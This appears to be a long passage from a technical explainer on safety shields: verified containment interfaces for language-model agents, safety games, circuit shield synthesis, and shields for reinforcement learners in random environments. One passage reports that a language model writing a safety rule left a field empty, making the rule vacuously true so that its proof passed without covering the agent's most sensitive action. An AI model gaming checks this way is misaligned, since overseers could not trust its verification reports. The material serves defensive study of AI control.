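They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Keel accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. It accepted every valid proof the old checker accepted and 16 more, and was 1.3 times as fast overall. The guarantee still depends on other things, including the part of the kernel that writes down the condition and the C compiler.

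Undecidability does not prevent engineers from proving a shield correct, because a shield is one particular program. CSER's point about Pythagoras therefore applies to the shield. Engineers can choose a simple design for it and prove that design correct, which they usually cannot do for the agent. For the company's rule, the core of the shield is a table with twelve entries, and the software that intercepts actions and applies the table is more likely to contain mistakes than the table itself.

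Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove properties of that surrounding software. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI model as a function with no code. They specify only that the function returns a value of type Action, which lists the kinds of action the software accepts. The proof therefore has to hold for every action the model could return at every step. It covers a model of any ability, including one trying to break the rule.

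The proof compares two descriptions of the software. One is an abstract model, for which safety is fairly easy to prove, and the other is a detailed model of how the software operates. A rule is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the current state s, the action a that the AI proposes, the external event e that results, and the next state s′. If the software rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. The company's rule would say that if s is Tainted, e is not a `send`.

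Moon and Varshney's Theorem 3.2 then requires the following:

1. In the abstract model, every step satisfies the rule, whatever actions the AI proposes.
2. The two models start in matching states.
3. Whenever the detailed model takes a step from a matching state, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching next state.
4. If a step in the abstract model satisfies the rule, so does the matching step in the detailed model.

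By induction, every step of the detailed model satisfies the rule. If every real external effect also corresponds to an event in the model, the guarantee extends to the running system.

They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents. They modelled its interface as four kinds of action and proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, can call only tools on an approved list, and cannot exceed a maximum number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

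These rules are simpler than the company's. The limits on files and tools need no memory of earlier actions, and the limit on steps needs only a counter. The theorem would also cover a rule with more memory, since the state s can include the current state of any DFA.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two small agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

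A valid proof can still be about the wrong rule. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney tested whether each proof failed when they removed its main content or introduced a plausible error. They also hid the program's code from the language model while it wrote the rule, so that the rule could not simply describe what the code already did. When they let the model see the code, they found a different problem. For one agent, the template for safety rules had no field for the agent's most sensitive action. The model left the nearest field empty, which made the rule about that field automatically true. The proof passed every test, although it did not cover the sensitive action. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

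They also state several limits of the guarantee. It holds only if every external effect passes through the verified interface, which is again the requirement of complete mediation. The proof is about a model of the software and leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. The guarantee does not cover rules about the content of what the agent writes, such as whether it is truthful. They therefore recommend also using a sandbox to limit the damage from bugs below the verified layer.

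The value of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney's agent had four kinds of action, so they could state precisely what it was allowed to do. If one of those actions had been a general command line, the proof would have shown only that the agent could run commands, which could do almost anything.

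## Building shields when the environment also acts

The enforcement loop refuses an action only if it would complete a bad prefix. This is enough for the office assistant, because after any refusal it can still do `other`, which never breaks the rule. A controller for a physical process may have no such harmless action. It can reach a state where it has broken no rule but anything it does next might break one.

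Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The shield has to slow the car long before the edge, because braking no longer helps once the next step would take the car over.

### A tank that can trap its controller

A small water tank, simplified from an example that Alshiekh and colleagues use, shows the same problem with few enough states to check by hand. The tank is safe at levels 1 to 6, and a controller opens and closes its inlet valve. In each step, the level rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 if it is closed. The exact change depends on how much water people draw off, which the controller cannot choose. To limit wear, the controller must also keep a newly chosen valve position for one more step.

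Suppose the level is 3, the valve has been closed for some time, and the controller opens it. The level will be 4 or 5 after this step, which is safe, and the valve rule allows the change, so a shield that checks only the next step would let it through. But if the level rises to 5, leaving the valve open for another step may raise it to 7, which is unsafe, and closing the valve would break the valve rule. The shield can then no longer guarantee that both rules will hold, so it has to block the opening one step earlier.

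### The safety game

Computer scientists treat this problem as a two-player game called a safety game. In each round, the shield's side picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that a model of the environment allows. The environment wins if play ever reaches a bad state. Otherwise, the shield's side wins. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even though real water users are not trying to flood the tank, because an absolute guarantee has to hold for every outcome in the model, including the worst one in every round.

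The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The following algorithm computes it:

1. Form the product of the specification automaton and the environment model.
2. Let W be the set of all product states that are not bad.
3. Delete from W any state that has no action whose every outcome stays in W.
4. Repeat step 3 until it deletes nothing more. W is then the winning region.

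If δ(s, a, e) is the next state when the agent takes action a in state s and the environment responds with e, the shield allows

{ a : δ(s, a, e) ∈ W for every e }.

Game theorists call this the maximally permissive strategy, and according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the original shields used it. The deletion works the same way in versions of the game where the environment moves first in each round.

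For the tank, the specification automaton has to remember which of four modes the valve is in: just opened, long open, just closed or long closed. With six levels, this gives 24 safe product states. The first pass of step 3 deletes three of them:

- just opened at level 5, because the valve must stay open and the level may reach 7;
- just opened at level 6, because the level will reach at least 7;
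- just closed at level 1, because the valve must stay closed and the level may fall to 0.

The second pass checks whether these deletions trap any other state. When the valve is long closed at level 3, opening it is no longer acceptable, since this may lead to "just opened at level 5". But the controller can leave the valve closed, so the state survives. Every other state also keeps at least one action, and the algorithm stops with 21 winning states. The shield then allows these valve positions:

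| Level | Long closed | Just opened | Long open | Just closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Open | Open | *Losing* |
| 2 | Either | Open | Open | Closed |
| 3 | Closed | Open | Either | Closed |
| 4 | Closed | Open | Either | Closed |
| 5 | Closed | *Losing* | Closed | Closed |
| 6 | Closed | *Losing* | Closed | Closed |

A shield that checks only the next step would differ from this table in three places. It would let the controller open a long-closed valve at level 3 or 4 and close a long-open valve at level 2.

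The algorithm is correct for two reasons. First, every state left in W has an action that keeps the play in W whatever the environment does, so a shield that starts there never reaches a bad state and always has an action to offer. Second, the environment can force a violation from every deleted state. If the first pass deleted the state, every action can lead directly to a bad state. If a later pass deleted it, every action can lead to a bad state or to one deleted earlier, where the same argument applies. So if the start state is not in W, no shield can guarantee the specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest lowering the safety requirement in such cases, where possible.

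For the office assistant's original rule, the algorithm deletes nothing, and the game yields the same shield as the simple loop. Under the three-hour clearance deadline considered earlier, the algorithm deletes every safe state except Clean, because the reviewer is part of the environment and may never answer. The resulting shield refuses every `read`.

### What happens to transparency

A shield built this way is not strictly transparent. If the controller opens the valve at level 3 and the level rises only to 4, the whole run may comply. The shield would still have blocked the opening, because it has to act before the level rises and the rise could have been larger.

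The shield does satisfy a weaker requirement, usually called minimal interference. It refuses an action only if, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any refused action, another environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action leads to a violation with non-zero probability, whatever the learner does afterwards.

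How much the shield interferes therefore depends heavily on the model. The model must include everything the real environment can do. It may include more, but extra outcomes can make the shield interfere more or make it impossible to build. Suppose an engineer is unsure about the water pressure and models the open valve as adding 1, 2 or 3 instead of 1 or 2. The algorithm then deletes all 24 states, leaving no shield. This happens because the level may fall to 1 after the valve has been closed for a long time, and the controller then has to open the valve. The next two steps could take the level to 4 and then 7.

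If the model leaves out something that can happen, the shield can still be built, but its guarantee may fail. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won for the shield's side once the environment does something the model rules out, and they call the resulting states "paradise states". This is reasonable when solving the game, since nobody can plan for behaviour outside the model. In a real tank, however, the guarantee ends if a leak the model rules out lowers the level by 3 in one step.

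### The cost of solving the game

A program that records how many acceptable actions each state has left can avoid scanning every state in each pass, which is slow if there are many passes. When it deletes a state, it checks only the transitions leading into that state and updates the counts for the states where those transitions start. It handles each transition at most once, so the time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. The tank has 24 states and 72 transitions.

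Linear time can still be long, because the graph is a product whose size multiplies with every component. If ten such tanks draw on one pump, so that opening one valve affects the others, the product has 24^10 states, or about 63 trillion. If the tanks are independent, ten separate shields with 24 states each are enough. Much of the practical work in shield synthesis is finding a model small enough to solve that still includes everything that matters for safety.

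### Shield synthesis for digital circuits

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues gave the field its name in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which was concerned with hardware. Engineers may want certainty about a few critical rules even when a circuit design is too complex to verify or comes from a supplier who does not share the source code. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output when necessary.

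A circuit has to produce an output in every clock cycle, so the shield cannot stop the system, as Schneider's mechanism does, or hold outputs back, as edit automata do. It must correct the output immediately, without knowing the next input. It also has to act as soon as the design's output would leave the winning region. If it waits until an output would reach a bad state, an input that it cannot change may already have made a violation unavoidable.

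Their running example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller must obey three rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both roads have red.
- Green never passes directly from one road to the other without both being red in between.

The first two rules need no memory, and the tool's shield for them consists of three logic gates. The last rule is harder to enforce because it depends on the previous output. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly outputs green for both roads. The shield can correct this to "farm road green" or "both red", but it can't determine which of these the controller should have output, and it needs that to check later outputs. Bloem and colleagues treat the controller as innocent until proved guilty, so their shield tracks both possibilities and drops one when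 a later output rules it out.

A k-stabilising shield also limits how long a correction may last. After the design makes an error, the shield changes the design's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the step with the error. If the design makes a second error during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small. The synthesis tool starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield or reaches a limit set by the user.

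Bloem and colleagues tested a 1-stabilising shield on a traffic-light controller with two planted bugs. One appeared only if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. The controller then switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield changed that single output to red for both roads. Keeping the farm road green for another step would have required the shield to correct the next output too. The other bug left the farm road green while an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield again made both lights red.

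For some specifications, no finite k is enough. Suppose a design must output either A forever or B forever, and its first output is C. The shield has to replace C with A or B, but the design may then output the other letter forever. A single error can therefore force the shield to correct every later output. Bloem and colleagues show how to detect such specifications in advance by solving a slightly harder kind of game.

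Tracking every possibility makes synthesis expensive. If R is the number of states in the automaton for the rules, and no rule is known in advance to hold, their bound on the running time is

O(k² · 4^R · R²).

The exponential factor appears because the shield may have to remember any subset of the R states. Bloem and colleagues measured the effect with rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection:

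| Rules combined | States | Inputs | Outputs | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | Not found | Over an hour |

The number of states alone does not explain these times. Two of the combinations have twelve states, but one took a tenth of a second and the other, which has more than twice as many outputs, did not finish. In another test, a rule required one event to happen before another within a deadline. Extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the synthesis time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the shield's size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates. Bloem and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice, because the critical rules for a system are usually few and simple.

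The bus arbiter example also showed a side effect of correcting outputs. One rule forbids starting a new data transfer before the current one has finished. A planted bug made the arbiter count a step too early, so it tried to start the next transfer too soon. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter's internal state still recorded a transfer in progress. The arbiter requested nothing more until that imaginary transfer was over, at which point the arbiter and the shield agreed again. The rules held throughout, but the system lost the time of a whole transfer. This is a good reason for a shield to report its refusals to any agent that can use the information.

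*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extends recovery to rules about real time, such as "once the light is on, it stays on for between 1 and 5 time units". It builds shields from automata with clocks. A system can break such a rule by doing nothing for too long, so the shield may take over at the last moment before further delay would leave the winning region. The paper also constructs shields that are guaranteed to return control to the system within a finite time or within a fixed limit.

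### Shields for agents that learn

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning. A learner has to try actions to find out what they do, so it will sometimes try dangerous ones. If it is only penalized for bad outcomes, it learns to avoid them only after experiencing some. A shield computed in advance can block dangerous actions from the first step.

The shield needs only a partial model of the environment. For the original water tank, which holds 100 litres, the engineer needs to know only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and that users draw off at most 1 litre a second. The engineer doesn't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent learns by trial and error. The controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states: six valve modes for each of 100 levels, an error state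 and a paradise state. The solution forbids opening the valve above level 93, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

The same winning region can be used to build a pre-shield, which lists the safe actions, or a post-shield, which corrects the agent's choice. With a pre-shield, the agent in effect learns in an environment with fewer actions. A post-shield also works with a trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shields easy to add. For other algorithms, a post-shield is usually simpler.

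When a post-shield corrects an agent's action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the correction. Suppose the agent proposes `open`, the shield executes `close`, and the environment returns a reward. The agent credits the reward to `close`. For `open`, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can record a penalty, which teaches it to avoid `open` without experiencing the damage. Or it can record the same reward, but then it never learns to avoid `open`, because proposing it has no bad effect. With either option, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

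The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The shield chooses a different action only if every action on the list is unsafe. This leaves more of the decision to the agent and lets it learn about several actions from one step.

If a learning algorithm converges in ordinary environments, meaning that it eventually settles on a best policy, it also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another ordinary environment. This assumes that the agent can observe the shield's state and that the shield's way of choosing replacement actions does not change over time.

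The experiments covered several small tasks:

- A robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Synthesis took two seconds. Only the learners without a shield ever received negative rewards. One of these faced large penalties for unsafe actions, and it never reached the maximum reward that the shielded learner reached.
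- On a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented every violation of the rules and left the agent's performance about the same.
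- With the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but those with a shield got there much sooner.

The version published in 2018 replaced Seaquest with a game like Pac-Man on an 18 × 5 grid. Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shield took less than seven seconds to compute and that the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

These results show that a shield can help learning as well as restrict it, because the agent spends no time on disasters. But all the tasks are small, and for the grid worlds the researchers gave the shield an exact model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also hinder learning, since visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise. In their demonstration, an agent learns to deliver packages by drone while a second drone is in the air. The shield assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a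 collision. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

### Rules that require progress

A shield that only prevents bad events may leave an agent safe but useless. For example, a warehouse robot should not drop a parcel, but it should also eventually deliver it. Eventual delivery is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes for the deletion algorithm to start from.

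A safety shield can sometimes help with liveness indirectly. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must eventually reach its destination. The shield can stop the drone from running its battery too low to get there. If the agent also tries random actions often enough, it will eventually arrive. The guarantee depends partly on this assumption about the agent, and safety shields are supposed to avoid such assumptions.

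*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) enforces liveness directly. This is difficult because if a rule requires eventual delivery, waiting forever breaks it, but waiting one more step never makes delivery impossible, so a shield has no reason to block any single wait. A safety game has one most permissive list of actions for each state, but no such list exists for liveness, because whether waiting is acceptable depends on how often the agent has already waited.

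Their shield is a post-shield that works from a "strategy template", which an algorithm computes from the game. The template sorts some of the actions into three kinds:

- unsafe actions, which the agent must never take;
- co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often;
- live groups, which are sets of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to states where such a group is available, it must keep taking actions from the group.

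The shield counts how often the agent has passed up each live group since last using it. If the policy gives an action in the group probability μ(a), the shield changes this to a weight of

μ(a) + γ · count,

where γ is a number that sets how strongly the shield pushes. It reduces the weight of a co-live action each time the agent takes it, and gives unsafe actions zero. It then rescales the weights into probabilities, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

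Suppose a robot at the loading bay delivers with probability 0.05 and wanders off with probability 0.95, and let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After ten missed chances, the weight for delivery is 1.05, so its probability is 1.05/2.00, or about 0.53. After 180 missed chances, the probability of wandering falls to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to deliver. The count then returns to zero.

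Anand and colleagues prove that a run that starts in the winning region satisfies the whole specification, including the liveness part. The earlier result limits a mechanism to enforcing safety properties only if it must leave every compliant run unchanged. Their shield does not meet that condition, because it changes the probabilities even for a robot that would have delivered a little later anyway. They prove instead that, for any history length and any positive bound, γ and θ can be set so that the shield lowers the probability of each acceptable history of that length by less than that bound.

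The method still requires that the agent can make progress whatever the environment does. If the company wants every file the office assistant reads to be cleared eventually, no choice of γ can ensure this, because only the reviewer can issue `clear`.

In tests on 383 random grids, a higher γ made the robot visit its target more often but earn less of the reward it was trained for. A user can adjust γ during a run, for example by raising it after an alarm, when the robot has to reach a safe area. The shield can also take on new goals without retraining the policy, as long as the robot is in a state from which it can achieve all of them together.

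Another test used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose motion has eight dimensions. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used a shield to direct it to a randomly placed landing pad. Their model was a 60 × 60 grid that ignored speed and rotation and assumed that each action moves the craft by one cell. Over 200 runs, the craft landed on the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a shield that enforced only safety, and 87% with the liveness shield. A model this crude cannot support guarantees about the real system, but the result suggests that shields can still be useful with such models.

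### How large a model synthesis can handle

The largest games in Anand and colleagues' tests came from a cooking game with two agents. They had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour on a machine with 32 processor cores. The shield is computed once, before the agent starts work. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

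Just thirty yes-or-no features give about 1.07 billion possible states, and each additional feature doubles that number. Engineers therefore try to leave out features that don't affect safety. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest dropping the temperature and the destination. The agent can still use both to choose among the safe actions.

A table cannot list every value of a real-valued input, such as a distance, so the shields in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reason about formulas instead. In tests with a simulated particle, calling these shields at every step multiplied the running time by 31 to 40. With a finite game, most of the computation happens before the agent runs, and each decision afterwards is a lookup in a table like the one for the tank.

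More computing power helps with larger models, but it doesn't correct errors in them. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can ensure that the agent never enters a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

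## Shields when the environment is random or unknown

Under the three-hour clearance deadline, the worst-case shield refuses every `read` because the reviewer might never answer. But suppose the reviewer has a 0.9 probability of answering in any given hour, independently of the other hours. A read then misses the deadline with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and few companies would block every read to avoid that risk.

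A shield that assumes the worst case could prevent some robots from doing anything. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a test task in which a robot crosses a 20 × 20 grid that contains lava. In each step there is a 4% chance that the robot slips, meaning that it makes a random move instead of the chosen one. In a worst-case game, the environment can choose a slip in every step and force the robot into the lava from almost anywhere, so the shield finds no action safe. But if a robot tries to stand still ten cells from the lava, the chance that it slips towards the lava in each of the next ten steps is at most 10⁻²⁰.

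Researchers therefore replace "never" with a limit ε on the probability that a run breaks the rule. If the company accepts a 1% chance per run of missing a deadline, the shield can allow ten reads but not eleven, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰ is just under 1% and 1 − 0.999¹¹ is over 1%.

### Risk in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a probabilistic model of an environment. It consists of states, actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It usually also gives a reward for each step, which the agent tries to maximise. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

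A safety rule may depend on earlier steps, so the designer forms the product of the MDP and the DFA for the bad prefixes, as in the safety game. The DFA adds no randomness, so the probability that a run breaks the rule equals the probability that the product reaches Bad.

Let V(x) be the lowest probability of ever reaching Bad that any policy can achieve from the product state x. It is 1 if x is already bad. Otherwise

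V(x) = minₐ R(x, a), where R(x, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′),

and V is the smallest solution of these equations. R(x, a) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards.

### Limits on single steps

In 2020, Jansen and colleagues proposed shields that compare each action with the safest one available. In the version that Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give, the shield allows action a if

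λ · R(x, a) ≤ V(x),

where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

Suppose a delivery robot passes through two rooms and then crosses a road, where it has an unavoidable 10% chance of an accident. Each room has a slow route without risk and a fast route with a 10% chance of an accident. In either room, V is 0.1, and the fast route has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is below V, so the shield allows the fast route. But a robot that takes it in both rooms has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With twenty rooms, the total is 89%. The risk grows because the shield calculates each action's risk as if the robot will take only slow routes afterwards, but allows the fast route again in the next room.

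The rule also works badly at the extremes. If V is 0, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, and if V is 0.5, it allows an action that makes a violation certain. These shields limit how much worse one action can be than another, but they guarantee nothing about the run as a whole.

### Why safety and transparency conflict

Heck and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a probabilistic shield might offer. Strong safety means that every policy run behind the shield breaks the rule with probability at most ε. Strong permissiveness means that the shield leaves unchanged every policy that already stays within this limit. These correspond to soundness and transparency. If ε is 0, the classical shield has both. For every ε strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both.

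Suppose the highest acceptable risk, ε, is 0.5, and a coin flip sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe action and one that certainly breaks the rule. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. A strongly permissive shield must allow both such policies, so it must allow the bad action in either room. But then it also allows a policy that takes the bad action in both rooms and breaks the rule every time.

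The shield can't distinguish these policies because its only input is the room that the agent enters. A limit on probability therefore fails the first of Schneider's conditions for monitoring, that each trace can be judged alone. A shield that could read the whole policy would do better, but the shield was supposed to work without reading it.

A designer can keep one strong guarantee and weaken the other. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far. For an agent that picks definite actions, it allows the next one as long as

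Σ Pr(hₜ) · (R(xₜ, aₜ) − V(xₜ)) ≤ ε − V(x₀),

where Pr(hₜ) is the probability of the history up to step t. With a 20% limit, the delivery robot has 0.1 to spend. The fast route in the first room uses 0.09. In the second room it would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. This works because the robot's journey has no branches apart from accidents. In the coin-flip example, the shield assumes that the agent would have behaved well in the other room, and it allows the bad action in both. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room and allows the bad action in neither. It is strongly safe, but in tests it blocked about as much as the classical shield.

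Between these two are strongly safe shields that would stop being safe if they were any more permissive. In the coin-flip example, one of them allows the bad action on the left and another allows it on the right. Heck and colleagues build towards such a shield gradually. They start from one that allows only the safest actions, go through logs of the agent's choices, and add each choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still has a risk of at most ε. The order matters, because an early addition can raise the risk so much that a more useful choice can't be added later.

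The shield can also learn from its own runs, but it must wait until a run ends to use what it has learned. If it updated itself during a run, it could allow the bad action on the left in a run that goes left, and the bad action on the right in a run that goes right. Each update looks safe, but together they allow the policy that always breaks the rule.

Heck and colleagues report that, in a simulation of a delivery drone with a 20% risk limit, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 24% without a shield.

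| Shield | Actions allowed | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no added risk | 20.7% | 0% |
| Limit on single steps | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built from logs | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Built during use | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from logs, memoryless | 23.9% | 5.4% |

A memoryless shield decides from the current state alone. For the delivery robot with a 20% limit, a shield with memory can allow the fast route in either room, provided the robot takes it only once. A memoryless shield has no record of the first room, so it has to permanently ban the fast route in one room. Its advantage is that one logged choice applies to every history that leads to the same state. In a power-management task, the memoryless shield allowed 92.4% of a similar agent's actions, slightly more than the 90.8% with full memory.

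### Declaring risk in advance

The conflict disappears if the agent has to declare how it will allocate its risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches a risk budget to each state, starting at ε. With every action, the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The shield checks that the probability-weighted average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget, and that no state gets less than the lowest risk achievable there.

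In the coin-flip example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and might assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. It can then take the bad action on the left but not on the right. The declaration gives the shield the information it lacked about the room the agent didn't enter. Since budgets never grow on average and a violation requires a budget of 1, the total risk is at most ε. The guarantee holds throughout training, and the restriction reduces the achievable reward by almost nothing. The guarantee requires correct transition probabilities, and the designer needs an upper estimate of V, because the usual method of computing V approaches it from below.

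### RECREG's backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG needs no such declarations, and two of its three modes don't need the probabilities either. It enforces any regular safety property by working in the product of the MDP and the DFA. It simultaneously trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to avoid Bad.

The backup policy receives the same penalty for a violation whenever it happens. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later penalties, which would encourage the policy to postpone a violation instead of preventing it.

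At step t, the shield works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action a.
2. The shield computes or estimates the probability of ever reaching Bad if the agent takes a now and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If this is below a limit εₜ, the agent takes a. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The per-step limits must add up to at most ε, so in a run of T steps each can be ε/T. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy records a value of zero for that action, so the policy gradually stops proposing it.

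RECREG's Theorem 1 states that if the backup policy alone has a risk below ε from the start, the shielded agent's risk is at most ε. But the proof leaves out the risk of the backup policy's own actions, and the bound fails in a two-step example. Suppose ε is 10% and both step limits are 5%. In the first step, every action has a 9% chance of an immediate violation, so the shield rejects the proposal and the backup policy takes the 9% risk. In the second step, the task policy proposes an action with a 4% risk, and the shield allows it even though a harmless action is available. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%.

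A backup action leaves the expected future risk unchanged, and an allowed task action raises it by at most εₜ, so the total risk stays below 2ε. A designer can restore the original bound by requiring the backup policy's initial risk and all the step limits to sum to at most ε.

Giving every step the same risk limit is very cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each step. This seems to miss delayed harm. If a step has a 10% chance of putting a robot on a slope from which it will certainly fall later, the step's immediate risk is zero, so the shield subtracts nothing from the budget.

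### What RECREG has to know

The three modes differ in how they obtain the risk in step 2.

| Mode | What it requires | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the first step of training |
| Model-based | Many visits to every state and action | With high probability, once the estimates are accurate enough |
| Model-free | Unlimited visits to every state and action | In the limit |

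The model-based mode counts how often each action led to each state and computes the risk from those frequencies. It looks only H steps ahead, which requires assuming that if an action's eventual risk reaches the limit, its risk within H steps does too. That assumption suits a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle, but not harm that builds up slowly.

By Theorem 2, the number of visits needed for each pair of state and action grows like

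(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A| |S| / β),

where ε′ is the permitted estimation error, which must be smaller than the step limit, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and β is a permitted chance of error. In the lava task, H is 4, there are 400 states, and an overall limit of 5% spread over 400 steps gives a step limit of 0.000125. Even without the logarithm and constants, that means about 400 billion visits to each of 2,000 pairs. At the 1,000 steps a second that this mode managed, collecting them would take about 26,000 years.

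Far less data may be enough in practice, but then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The visits also have to include dangerous actions, which the shield can't yet judge reliably, so an engineer would want to collect them in a simulator. The model-free mode, which learns the risk directly, has a similar difficulty. Its convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, but a working shield blocks some of them.

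The DFA does not increase the amount of data needed, because the designer already knows it. After one step in the environment, the software can compute what would have happened from every DFA state and learn from all of these outcomes. Without this technique, the model-free mode learned slowly and was much less safe in a test with a 22-state rule.

### RECREG in tests

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the model-based and model-free modes on nine small tasks, with required safety probabilities from 95% to 99%. They averaged ten training runs, using the last 100 episodes of each. They write that both modes match the required level in almost all cases. In their tables, however, each mode's average falls below the required level in four of the nine tasks, although some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

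A game like Pac-Man with a required level of 99% shows how much the shield's knowledge matters:

| Method | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no shield | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |

The agent was both safe and successful when it had the true probabilities, but with estimated probabilities it fell just short of 99% safety and received almost no reward. None of the other methods that had to learn the environment reached 99% either.

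The exact mode also earned more reward than the risk-budget method in all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. They attribute this to the budgets, which give the agent many more choices to learn about. In one of the four, a video-buffering task, the exact mode's measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%, but the shortfall is within the statistical error.

For larger environments, neural networks that learn to predict the environment replaced the tables. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000, and the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700. These are good results, but any guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned network. The limit on the probability of a violation was 1% per step, and episodes ran for up to 27,000 steps,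 so the limits don't add up to a useful bound on a whole episode.

### Probabilities known within error bounds

An estimate from a small sample can be badly wrong. Suppose the company has logged 1,000 reads and the reviewer met the deadline every time. The simplest estimate of the chance of a missed deadline is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would allow any number of reads. A standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 0 to about 0.37%. A cautious shield with a limit of 1% per run would use the upper end and allow two reads. With only 100 logged reads, the upper end is 3.6%, so the shield would block every read.

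In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a whole MDP. They compute an interval for every transition probability and treat the environment as an opponent that may choose any probabilities inside the intervals. The shield again uses risk budgets, but checks them against the opponent's most dangerous choice. This falls between the worst-case game, where the environment picks the outcome, and an ordinary MDP, where the transition probabilities are fixed.

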